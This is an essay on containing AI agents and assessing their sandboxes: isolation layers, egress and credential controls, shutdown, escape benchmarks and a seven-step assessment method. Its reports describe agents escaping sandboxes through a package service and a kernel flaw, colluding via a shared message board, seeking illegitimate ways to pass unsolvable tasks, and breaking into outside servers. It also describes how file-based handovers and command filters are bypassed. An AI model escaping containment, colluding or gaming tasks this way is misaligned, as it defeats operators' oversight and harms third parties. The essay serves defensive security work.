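Attackers can also try again. If each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. If an attacker must get through two such layers in the same attempt, success takes 10,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who gets through the first layer can often stay there and work on the second. Each layer then takes about 100 attempts, for a total of 200.

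So the benefit of multiplying probabilities largely disappears when an attacker can keep partial progress. An operator can restore some of that benefit by resetting the environment often, which makes the attacker start again, and by detecting failed attempts before they number in the hundreds. This matters more with agents than with human intruders, because an agent can easily retry all night.

### The layers that add most

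The most useful additions limit different things, and each leaves something for another layer to handle.

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reachable features | The number of flaws that sandboxed software can trigger | Flaws in the features it needs |
| Quick patching | The time during which a published flaw works | Flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Short-lived environments | Partial progress, and contamination of the next job | Anything saved outside the environment |
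| No credentials inside | What a thief can take away | Misuse of the agent's access while it runs |
| Egress control enforced outside | Where the software can send data or attack next | The approved destinations |
| Dedicated machine | What shares a kernel, memory and processor with the agent | Services the agent can reach over the network |
| Logs kept elsewhere | An intruder's ability to hide what happened | Harm that nobody reads about in time |
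| Tested means of shutdown | How long the harm continues | Harm done before someone acts |

Short-lived environments are practical only if they start quickly, so some systems keep a supply ready. Logs need to be sent to another machine as events happen, because software that controls a kernel can alter any record the kernel stores. The logs also need to be monitored, since a sudden rise in refused requests is one of the clearer signs that something has started to misuse an agent.

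#### Credentials

Some commercial services, like SideKernel, keep an agent's tokens in a program outside the sandbox. Cloudflare (2026) describes one such program that adds the tokens to outgoing web requests. Vercel's firewall does the same, according to *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan* (Tuttle, 2026).

To add a token to an encrypted request, the program outside the sandbox has to decrypt the request. Cloudflare gives each sandbox its own certificate authority, which certifies the program's identity so that the sandbox accepts the connection. The authority's private key stays outside the sandbox. The program can then read all the traffic it handles, including any private data, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

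This prevents theft of the token but not its misuse. If the token permits deleting a code repository, an agent can ask the outside program to send a deletion request, and the service will carry it out. The token's permissions therefore need to be narrow.

#### Egress control

Egress control limits which network destinations the sandboxed software can contact. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that a program with unrestricted outbound traffic can send away anything it can read without leaving its microVM. The post also mentions ways filters fail, such as treating an empty list of approved destinations as permission for everything. Refusing all traffic except to named destinations is the safer default, and an operator should confirm that it still applies when the list is empty or the filter crashes.

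Anthropic warns in its documentation that code running in its sandbox may be able to reach servers that aren't on the list of allowed names, because by default the software judges a connection by the name the client supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Where this matters, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

Even a perfect list of approved servers controls only which servers the sandbox contacts directly. In October 2026, the security company AIR found the flaw in Vercel's network filter that Smalley describes. The flaw let an approved server pass data on to one that wasn't approved. The filter detected nothing wrong because the sandbox never contacted the forbidden server. AIR knew of no attacks that had used the flaw, and Vercel told AIR it needed time to work out a fix.

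Designers should approve a network destination only after asking what it can do with the data it receives. Untrusted software can send stolen data to a package registry that accepts uploads, or to a code-hosting site where anyone can open an account. A private copy of the registry that only allows downloads is much safer, and no connection at all is safer still when the task permits it.

#### Shutdown, and OpenAI's measures

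In September 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch then failed too. We can't tell from one incident whether the two failures had a common cause, but it is a reason not to assume that shutdown will work when another layer fails.

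OpenAI has since changed both layers. It no longer gives frontier models internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

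OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes different main measures for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI relies on sandboxes during research, tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely when staff begin to use it, and adds protections against misuse by customers after release. Strict containment makes most sense at the start, because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

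OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment, and that they found ways across several of its boundaries. That is a reason to have more than one boundary and not to treat any list of measures as proof that they work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that the company is still working towards a full, evidence-based argument for the safety of each training run.

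Stopping a program quickly requires a quick decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On a connection that carries 125 megabytes per second, a program could send about 4 gigabytes in 35 seconds and 225 gigabytes in half an hour. Shutdown can therefore interrupt the theft of a large model if someone acts at once, but a password takes only a fraction of a second to send, so the only way to protect it is to keep it out of the sandbox.

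### Two layered designs

#### Red Hat's two sandboxes

In July 2026 Red Hat tested a design that runs NVIDIA's OpenShell inside a small virtual machine created by the Kata Containers software. OpenShell filters a coding agent's network connections and restricts which files it can access, while the virtual machine gives the agent a separate kernel. Red Hat set up the same agent with each protection alone and with both, and ran two attacks against each setup. One tried to send secrets to an outside server, and the other used Copy Fail to alter a file shared with other containers.

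| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out secrets | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy Fail | Blocked | Altered file appeared in another container | Blocked |

Red Hat was right to run the first attack as a direct command instead of trying to trick the model, because the test then didn't depend on whether the model would refuse.

The result supports using both protections, because only OpenShell stopped the leak and only the virtual machine stopped Copy Fail. But this leaves just one effective layer against each attack. If that layer fails 1% of the time, the combined design also fails 1% of the time against that attack. Red Hat accurately describes the layers as complementary rather than redundant, so their failure rates can't be multiplied as they could be for independent layers that block the same attack.

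OpenShell's network filter also depends on the guest's kernel, because it runs inside the virtual machine, and the test didn't examine this dependence. Software that took over the guest's kernel could switch the filter off and send data out, and the virtual machine wouldn't block the traffic. A second network filter outside the virtual machine would close this gap. It could be very simple, because OpenShell would still do the detailed filtering in normal conditions.

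Red Hat sells the platform that provides the virtual machines, and it calls OpenShell an early-stage project.

#### A seven-layer design for Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many machines, called nodes. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes a design for agents that help to manage such a system. The starting assumption is that an attacker fully controls the agent, so every protection has to work without the model's cooperation. The seven layers cover:

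1. the agent's identity
2. its permissions
3. the isolation of code it runs
4. its network access
5. its use of tools
6. secrets and other data
7. detection and response

The agent can't contact Kubernetes directly. It sends each request to a gateway, which checks the tool and the exact parameters. If the request passes, a tool server that holds the necessary credentials forwards it to the Kubernetes API server. The API server checks the request again before carrying out any changes.

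In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an attacker plants an instruction in a log file to shut down an online shop's checkout by reducing it to zero running copies. The agent that reads the log can't change anything itself and reports to a planning agent. If the planning agent is fooled, the gateway rejects its request to shut down the checkout, and if the gateway is misconfigured, the API server rejects it. Podala Narasimha counts these as three independent points of enforcement.

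The paper's sample rules suggest the layers are less independent than that. The gateway's rule and the API server's rule both forbid zero copies, but neither rejects a request for one copy, which could also bring down a busy checkout. This is the same kind of gap as the forgotten 180-degree angle. In production, the gateway would at least ask a person to approve the change.

The sample rule for the API server also applies only to the agents' own accounts, but requests normally arrive from tool servers, which have different accounts. An operator who copied the rule unchanged would have one automatic check instead of the two counted in the example. Elsewhere in the paper, Podala Narasimha says the rules should cover the tool servers too. This kind of mistake stays hidden until someone switches off the gateway's check to see whether the API server still refuses forbidden requests, a kind of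 test the paper recommends.

For code that an agent writes, the design uses a new gVisor or Kata sandbox for each session, with no credentials and usually no network connection. A monitor ends any process that tries to read a credential file. But the monitor and the suggested network filter both work through the node's kernel, so an escape that takes over that kernel would defeat them along with the sandbox. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that the design trusts this kernel.

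Keeping credentials out of the sandbox would still help after such an escape, provided that nothing else on the node holds any. Operators should therefore run the gateway and the tool servers on different nodes from the sandboxes. They should also check who updates the sandbox software. Google and Microsoft manage it on their Kubernetes services, but on Amazon's the customer has to install and patch it.

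The planned shutdown is layered in the same way. One rehearsed action revokes the agent's accounts, ends its sessions at the gateway, cuts off its network access and stops its processes. Even if a process survives, it has no accepted identity for making requests.

The paper is a design study and reports no measurements of security or speed, but the design has foreseeable drawbacks. Blocking the network breaks tools that look up documentation, and people who have to approve many requests start approving them without reading them.

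### Escapes that need no kernel flaw

Even when all these layers work, the agent's output can cause harm outside the sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases the agent only wrote files in the project folder, as its rules allowed. A trusted program outside the sandbox, such as a code editor's extension, then read those files and acted on them with the user's full permissions.

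Some files in a project folder tell other programs which commands to run when someone opens, builds or tests the project. Developers used to write these files themselves, so the people who built the tools that read them had little reason to distrust them.

A stronger sandbox does not prevent this. If a microVM shares the project folder with its host, the editor on the host reads the same files, and the hypervisor does not block it because the access breaks no rule.

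Cohen and colleagues found other, similar weaknesses. Some tools approved commands by name, although a harmless-sounding command can do much more with different options. Others let the agent contact a privileged service on the host, which then did work that the agent's own rules prohibited. One sandbox blocked only a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete.

The companies had fixed five of the seven problems by the time of publication. Google lowered the priority of the two in Antigravity because it considered them difficult to exploit, a decision that The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* also reports. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this kind of handover, so they benefit if the risk seems urgent. Still, the fixes suggest that most of the companies took the reports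 seriously.

The remedy is to treat whatever comes out of a sandbox as untrusted input. The tool can block an agent from changing files that start programs, or ask the user first. The editor's helper programs can run in the same sandbox as the agent. If the agent works on a separate machine, it can submit its changes for review, and the owner can wait until the review is done before opening them on the main computer.

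### Stronger walls or better rules

These findings bear on a dispute about where to spend effort. Multikernel Technologies, the company where Wang works, argues that stronger isolation doesn't address the usual failures of agents, which more often delete the wrong files or send data to the wrong place than attack a kernel. It argues that precise rules about files and destinations address those failures directly. Wang and Zheng also consider containers and microVMs a poor fit for agents on developers' machines, because they require privileges, image management and start-up time. The company has a commercial interest here, since Wang co-wrote Sandlock, which uses such rules.

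The known cases mostly support the claim about frequency. A microVM wouldn't have saved the 48,000 files that Claude Code deleted if the user had shared them with the VM, and the escapes through project files needed no kernel flaw. But lost files are easier to notice than a stolen key, so quiet attacks are probably more common than the reported cases suggest.

The main reply, from Red Hat, is that such rules still depend on the kernel. In its test with Copy Fail, OpenShell's file restrictions stayed in force but gave no protection. The price of a kernel exploit has also fallen to around $1,280, so how often these exploits were used in the past is a poor guide to what agents or their attackers will do next.

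*The Sandboxing Manifesto* (The Reliability Engineering) goes further and says that an environment isn't a sandbox if its safety depends on the host's kernel. Taken literally, that definition would exclude Firecracker, which relies on the host kernel's KVM, and nearly everything else that people use.

Rules and isolation protect against different failures, and rules add so little overhead that it is rarely a reason to leave them out of a microVM. Which to add first depends on the machine. A developer running one agent on a personal laptop should first limit the folders, credentials and network destinations the agent can reach and keep a backup elsewhere, because those steps prevent or repair the losses people have reported. A company that runs strangers' code on shared servers should start with isolation, because one kernel flaw there can expose every customer at once, even if the rules restrict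 which folders the code can reach.

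## Assessing an AI agent together with the system it runs on

The laptop and the shared server might run the same agent. A test of the agent's program would give the same result on both, but a kernel flaw would do far more damage on the server. An agent's safety depends on its program, its settings and the machine it runs on, so testing the program alone can't show whether the agent is safe to run.

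In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gives two reasons to assess an AI agent together with the system it runs on. A well-behaved model can still carry out a destructive command if nothing around it sets limits, and an attacker who takes over a model gains nothing if the system refuses every harmful action. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on the same test, so an operator can't look up a score for a particular agent in a particular sandbox.

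An agent's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, also affects what the agent attempts. OpenAI measured how often its models attacked the infrastructure around them during a hacking test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower in a customer product's harness, with its usual instructions, than in a plainer research set-up. A result from one harness may therefore greatly understate or overstate the risk in another.

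### How established schemes treat the environment

Evaluators of security products dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. The international standard Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) requires a document that lists the threats a product should resist and the maker's assumptions about the product's surroundings. A laboratory then evaluates the product under those assumptions but does not check whether any particular customer meets them.

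The US government's Common Criteria requirements for general-purpose operating systems assume that the hardware is trustworthy and leave it out of scope. If a buyer installs a certified operating system on a server whose memory is vulnerable to Rowhammer, the certificate is still valid, but the server doesn't meet the assumption behind it.

Composite evaluation fills part of this gap. Evaluators developed it for smart cards, such as bank cards and electronic passports, because one company usually makes the chip and another writes the software. One laboratory evaluates the chip. The laboratory that evaluates the finished card reuses that result, checks that the software follows the chip maker's security instructions, and attacks the chip and software together. If the chip's evaluation is too old, someone has to reassess the chip, because attacks improve over time.

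An operator can use the same method for an agent by collecting a sandbox vendor's evidence, checking that the installation meets the vendor's conditions, and testing the combination. But the full certification process would suit an agent poorly, because a smart card's design stays fixed for years, while an agent's server may get a new kernel every week and a new model every few months.

NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190, 2017) treats the host's operating system as part of container security, along with the containers themselves, their images, the registries that store the images, and the software that manages containers across machines. It recommends that containers share a kernel only if they have the same purpose, sensitivity and exposure to threats, so an agent that runs unreviewed code would not share one with a payroll database. The guide also recommends using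 hardware to verify which firmware and software a machine has started, although a verified component can still contain a flaw.

#### Guidance on agents

In October 2026 three US agencies published guidance on agents that act outside their instructions, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI, following an executive order of 29 September. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Several of its practices would be useful in any assessment of a sandbox:

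- Map the channels through which an agent could leave something behind or communicate without permission.
- Send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently.
- Test the controls before relying on them, and let AI systems attack them only where a stray action couldn't harm a critical system.
- Verify and strengthen the containment before restarting agents after an incident.

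*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, under the guidance, security teams should evaluate the risk from the harness, the host and the network as well as from the model.

More detailed official controls for agents are still in preparation. In its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In October 2026 the project's page still listed these uses as proposed and had an outline only for predictive AI. A separate NIST draft (2026), open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on agents and gives them common names.

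### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an agent can escape from a container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built and used it. The team planted a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four are in the software that manages containers across machines, eight in the settings and software that run a single container, and six in the kernel.

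The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so an agent that escapes is still confined. A run succeeds only if the agent retrieves a particular file from the virtual machine, outside the container. The agent knows that its goal is to escape but not which weakness is present.

A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by estimating how long a specialist would need, and two others checked the ratings. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The largest models did well at difficulties 1 and 2, which mostly involved common configuration mistakes. At difficulty 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%). No model solved any task at difficulty 4 or 5.

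A failed run doesn't always mean the model lacked the ability to escape. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped working before its tokens ran out. A different harness or a more persuasive instruction might have kept it working. An operator who treats a low score as proof that a model can't escape may be relying on its tendency to stop early.

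#### The update

Within two months of the first results, Marchand and colleagues tested four newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, including those at difficulties 4 and 5. The last column below assumes that all 90 planned runs (18 tasks, five attempts each) took place.

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs in which the sandbox stopped responding | Approximate success rate |
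|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in about half its runs (the paper gives 49% in one place and 56% in another). The newer models had 40 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves. This may not matter much to an operator, because anyone who can switch to a newer model can usually also let it work for longer.

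The crashes are more serious than a simple failure count suggests. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the agent crashed its own sandbox while attempting an exploit. Marchand and colleagues count these runs as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent. But some crashes took down the whole virtual machine, which on a shared server would also stop other people's work.

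#### What a score leaves out

Marchand and colleagues excluded hardware side channels, escapes through the hypervisor, unknown flaws, and attempts to persuade the people running the test. They also had no intrusion detection system. The benchmark can't show whether a virtual machine would contain the same agent, because the test relies on one as its outer layer of containment. The results do support advice that Marchand and colleagues cite from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is to use a hypervisor as a minimum and put the container inside it.

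The team also found four unintended escape routes in its own environment while developing the tests. Two used default login details that were still active in the virtual machine, and another used a kernel flaw that the team had not meant to include in that task. The researchers closed the routes after reading the records of successful runs. Since specialists building an escape test overlooked these flaws, an ordinary operator will probably overlook similar ones. Assessors should therefore examine how an agent escaped as well as how often.

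### OpenAI's incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. Agents still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers.

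Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The sandboxes could contact a service that supplied software packages, and that service could contact the internet. OpenAI had set up the service partly to keep agents from contacting public registries directly. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, and left each other notes in its storage. On 9 July, two agents also independently gained root access to the virtual machines their sandboxes ran in. OpenAI's network controls then stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, but that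 agent reached it through the package service.

In a separate episode on 19 July, agents used a known kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to escape a container that ran the package service and become root on the machine underneath. From there they spread to other OpenAI systems. OpenAI says this episode played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the flaw as recently disclosed and reports that agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*, reports that CISA has since added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities with known attacks.

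#### Which assumptions failed

Several assumptions about the environment failed, and a different check could have exposed each one:

| Assumption | What happened | Check that could have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't communicate with each other | They left notes in the shared package service | List every place where two sandboxes can both write |
| Agents can't reach the internet | They reached it through the package service | For every service an agent can contact, list what that service can contact |
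| The kernel confines the package service | A published kernel flaw gave agents root on its host | Compare the kernel of every reachable host with new vulnerability notices |
| Every task has a permitted solution | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Remove tasks that nobody has solved, or give agents a way to stop |
| An alarm leads someone to stop the run | On 27 June responders traced an alert to the evaluation but let it continue | Rehearse alarms, and decide beforehand which ones stop a run |

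Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks began looking for other ways to pass. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

An inventory could have shown that all the sandboxes shared one package service with internet access, and that OpenAI was relying on that service to resist attack. It would not have revealed the unknown flaws in the service. The original controls addressed uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor records of what each agent did. A reviewer who treated the service as a target would have had reason to put a second network filter behind it.

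The kernel flaw should have been easier to find because it was already public. But an assessor who checked only the machines running the agents' sandboxes could have missed it, since the flawed kernel was on the machine running the package service. The inventory has to include the host of every service that an agent can reach.

#### The decision to resume

OpenAI also restarted its evaluations too soon. On 5 July it responded to an outage of the package service, found that someone or something had gained administrator access, and made repairs. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents got out again on 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company didn't yet understand what the message board and internet access meant for its containment. An internal team had noticed both in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage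 didn't know how significant these findings were.

OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and controls network access at two separate layers, the sandbox and the wider cluster. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its detection with this incident in mind.

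Johnson says that Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported in summer 2026 that models had escaped from test environments and broken into real systems.

### An assessment in seven steps

The smart-card method and the failures at OpenAI suggest the following order of work:

1. Write down what needs protection, which rules protect it, and where the boundaries are.
2. List the kernel, drivers, firmware and shared hardware, along with every service the agent can reach.
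3. For each rule, name the components that enforce it.
4. Mark each component as tested, vouched for or assumed.
5. Test the whole system inside an outer containment.
6. Write a scope statement.
7. List the events that void the result.

A component counts as tested if the assessors tried to make it fail in the configuration the operator will use. It counts as vouched for if someone else has supplied evidence, such as an audit or a proof, and the assessors have checked that the conditions the evidence depends on hold on this machine. Every other component counts as assumed. A vendor's statement that its product is secure doesn't count as evidence.

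#### A container on a shared GPU server

Suppose three teams at a company share a server with several GPUs, and one team wants to run a coding agent there in an ordinary container. The agent needs a GPU for some tests. The model runs on an outside provider's servers, and the agent can download packages from a mirror on the company's network.

The main assets are the other two teams' unreleased models, the token the agent uses to submit code, and the server's availability. The most important rule is that the agent's code must not read or change the other teams' models. Under two other rules, the code may send network traffic only to the mirror and the model provider, and it may not stop other people's jobs.

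The assessors should take the inventory from the running machine. Purchase records and configuration files can be wrong, and an installed update may still be waiting for a restart. The inventory for the main rule could look like this:

| Component | What the rule needs from it | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container settings | No access to the host's folders and no extra privileges | Tested | Assessors inspect the settings and try forbidden reads |
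| Host kernel | No flaw that the agent's code can reach | Vouched for against published flaws, otherwise assumed | The distributor's fixes are installed and running |
| GPU driver and container toolkit | No flaw that opens a way to the host or another container | Vouched for against published flaws, otherwise assumed | NVIDIA's fixes are installed |
| GPU firmware | Separation between the teams' jobs | Assumed | None |
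| Processor | No leaks between programs | Vouched for against published leaks, otherwise assumed | The kernel reports that the fixes are active |
| Memory | No bit flips that a program can cause | Assumed | ECC is on, but nobody has tested these modules |
| Package mirror and its host | No route from the agent to the other teams' files | Tested | Assessors try to reach the server's other services through it |

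The table omits the harness because a script that the agent runs can bypass the harness's checks. But the harness can have flaws of its own, so the inventory should include its version. Rashidi lists two such flaws in Claude Code, both now fixed, that could run a stranger's code or leak keys before the user had agreed to trust a project.

#### Running the tests

The assessors should experiment on a second server rather than the server itself. The second server needs the same hardware and software versions, harmless files in place of the real models, and no connection to the company's other systems. It serves the same purpose as the outer virtual machine in SandboxEscapeBench, but a separate machine is better here because the test includes the GPU and its driver.

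Assessors can begin by issuing each forbidden request directly as a command, as Red Hat did when it tested OpenShell, because a written rule can fail even when it looks sound. Rashidi describes an automated test of 1,709 lists of banned commands from public projects, in which 69% to 99% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

Next, the assessors can switch off one layer at a time to see whether the others still block forbidden actions, then give the agent ordinary tasks and at least one impossible task. The OpenAI incidents suggest that the impossible task will reveal more. Finally, the assessors can stop the agent while it is busy and confirm that all its processes and network sessions have ended.

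The number of attempts limits what a clean result can show. If an agent fails to escape in *n* independent attempts, the highest escape rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If an agent fails to escape in five attempts, its true escape rate could still be as high as 45%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts with no escapes. Even then, the limit applies only to the same model, token budget and type of task. It doesn't cover an attacker who plants a new exploit in a web page for the agent to run.

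A copy is also a poor guide to some hardware faults. Two memory modules with the same part number can differ in how easily their bits flip, so testing the second server's memory still leaves the first server's untested, and any claim about it remains an assumption.

#### The scope statement

After these tests, the assessors still can't truthfully claim that the agent is unable to read the other teams' models. An accurate statement would be something like this:

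> The agent did not reach the other teams' models in 300 attempts on a copy of the server. This result applies to the agent, model, settings and component versions in the inventory. We tested the container's settings, the package mirror, the network rules and the shutdown. We rely on suppliers' fixes for published flaws in the kernel, the GPU driver and the processor. We did not test for unknown flaws in those components, nor did we test the GPU's firmware or the server's memory. A fault in any of them could expose the other teams' models.

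The last sentence is the most useful to a manager because it connects an untested component to a loss. Wijk and colleagues described the scope of their OpenAI investigation well. They stated its dates, their six days on site and OpenAI's right to remove non-public information. They also said that they hadn't examined the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so readers can see that the findings don't cover the kernel episode.

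#### Events that void the result

Some changes require a new assessment, and others only a repeat of the relevant tests:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a much larger token budget | Repeat all tests that involve the agent |
| A new tool, shared folder, credential or network destination | Review the boundaries and repeat the tests they affect |
| More valuable data arrives on the server | Start again from the first step |
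| Someone publishes a serious flaw in a listed component | Suspend the agent or block access to the component until the fix is running |
| An update to the kernel, driver or firmware | Install it, then repeat the short tests |
| The agent does something nobody can explain | Stop, and don't resume until someone has explained it |

Security updates shouldn't wait for a new assessment, because an unpatched kernel with a valid assessment is more dangerous than a patched one whose tests are a day out of date.

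The last row would have applied at OpenAI in late May, when staff first saw message board activity and forbidden internet access. Under the October guidance, that would already count as a control incident, because agents had got around their operator's controls without being told to. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company.

#### The same agent on a dedicated machine

Now suppose the company moves the agent to a separate computer with its own GPU. The model, harness and container image stay the same. The computer holds a copy of one project and a token that only allows the agent to submit changes for review. Another machine filters the computer's network traffic, and the other teams' models stay on the original server.

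| Component | On the shared server, do the other teams' models depend on it? | On the dedicated machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, GPU driver and container toolkit under the agent | Yes | No |
| GPU firmware | Yes | No, as long as the card stays in this machine |
| Processor and memory under the agent | Yes | No |
| Network filter on another machine | Only to stop stolen data from leaving | Yes |
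| Company services that the agent can reach | Yes | Yes |
| Review of the code that the agent submits | Yes | Yes |

For this rule, the list no longer includes any of the components that the assessors had to make assumptions about on the shared server. They can test the network filter and the reachable services by ordinary means. They can also assume that the agent's code fully controls its computer, and then check what it can do from there.

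After the move, the agent can still damage its copy of the project or misuse its token, and reviewers can still miss malicious code. The company also has to buy another GPU, which may be idle much of the time. But the claim about the other teams' models now has far better support, without any change to the agent's program.

### How deep an assessment should go

One objection is that this kind of assessment never ends. Each layer depends on another, so a consistent assessor would eventually have to inspect the factory that made the processor. No operator can do that, and chip makers wouldn't give most customers the necessary access.

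Nobody can test everything, so an assessor has to choose where to stop. That choice should depend on what the operator could lose and what the agent can do. An assessment that covers only the agent's program leaves the reader to guess what the assessor assumed about the rest of the system.

The value at risk should limit the effort spent on an assessment. Testing a computer's memory is pointless if the computer holds only public code and has no useful network access, but its memory is worth examining if it holds a key that signs software for millions of users. For each layer, assessors can compare the effort of examining it with the effort of moving the asset elsewhere. Moving the asset also leaves fewer components to examine.

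The danger also depends on the agent's ability. The first models tested in SandboxEscapeBench mainly exploited simple mistakes, and for an agent at that level, checking the configuration and installing updates would remove most of the danger. An operator should expect a model like Mythos Preview to be able to exploit any published flaw within reach. Marchand and colleagues found that many of the original runs cost about $1 each, so even a small company can afford to test its container settings with a capable model.

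The agent's own ability doesn't always limit the attacks it can carry out, however. If a web page can give the agent instructions, it can also supply an exploit that someone else wrote, and a model too weak to write the exploit may still be able to run it. An operator whose agent reads material from strangers should therefore plan for what those strangers are able to do.

A long list of untested components can also become a disclaimer that nobody reads. To prevent that, the assessors should list the largest possible losses first, and a named person with the authority to stop the project should accept the risk of those losses in writing. According to Johnson, the October guidance similarly calls for company leaders to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after being told the risks.

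The guidance also encourages companies to bring in independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't use established security firms. The work needs both kinds of reviewer, because a security firm can better check a kernel, a network filter or a GPU driver, while people who study how models behave could more easily understand the message board. An operator who can afford only one outside reviewer should choose based on which components in the inventory are still marked as assumed.
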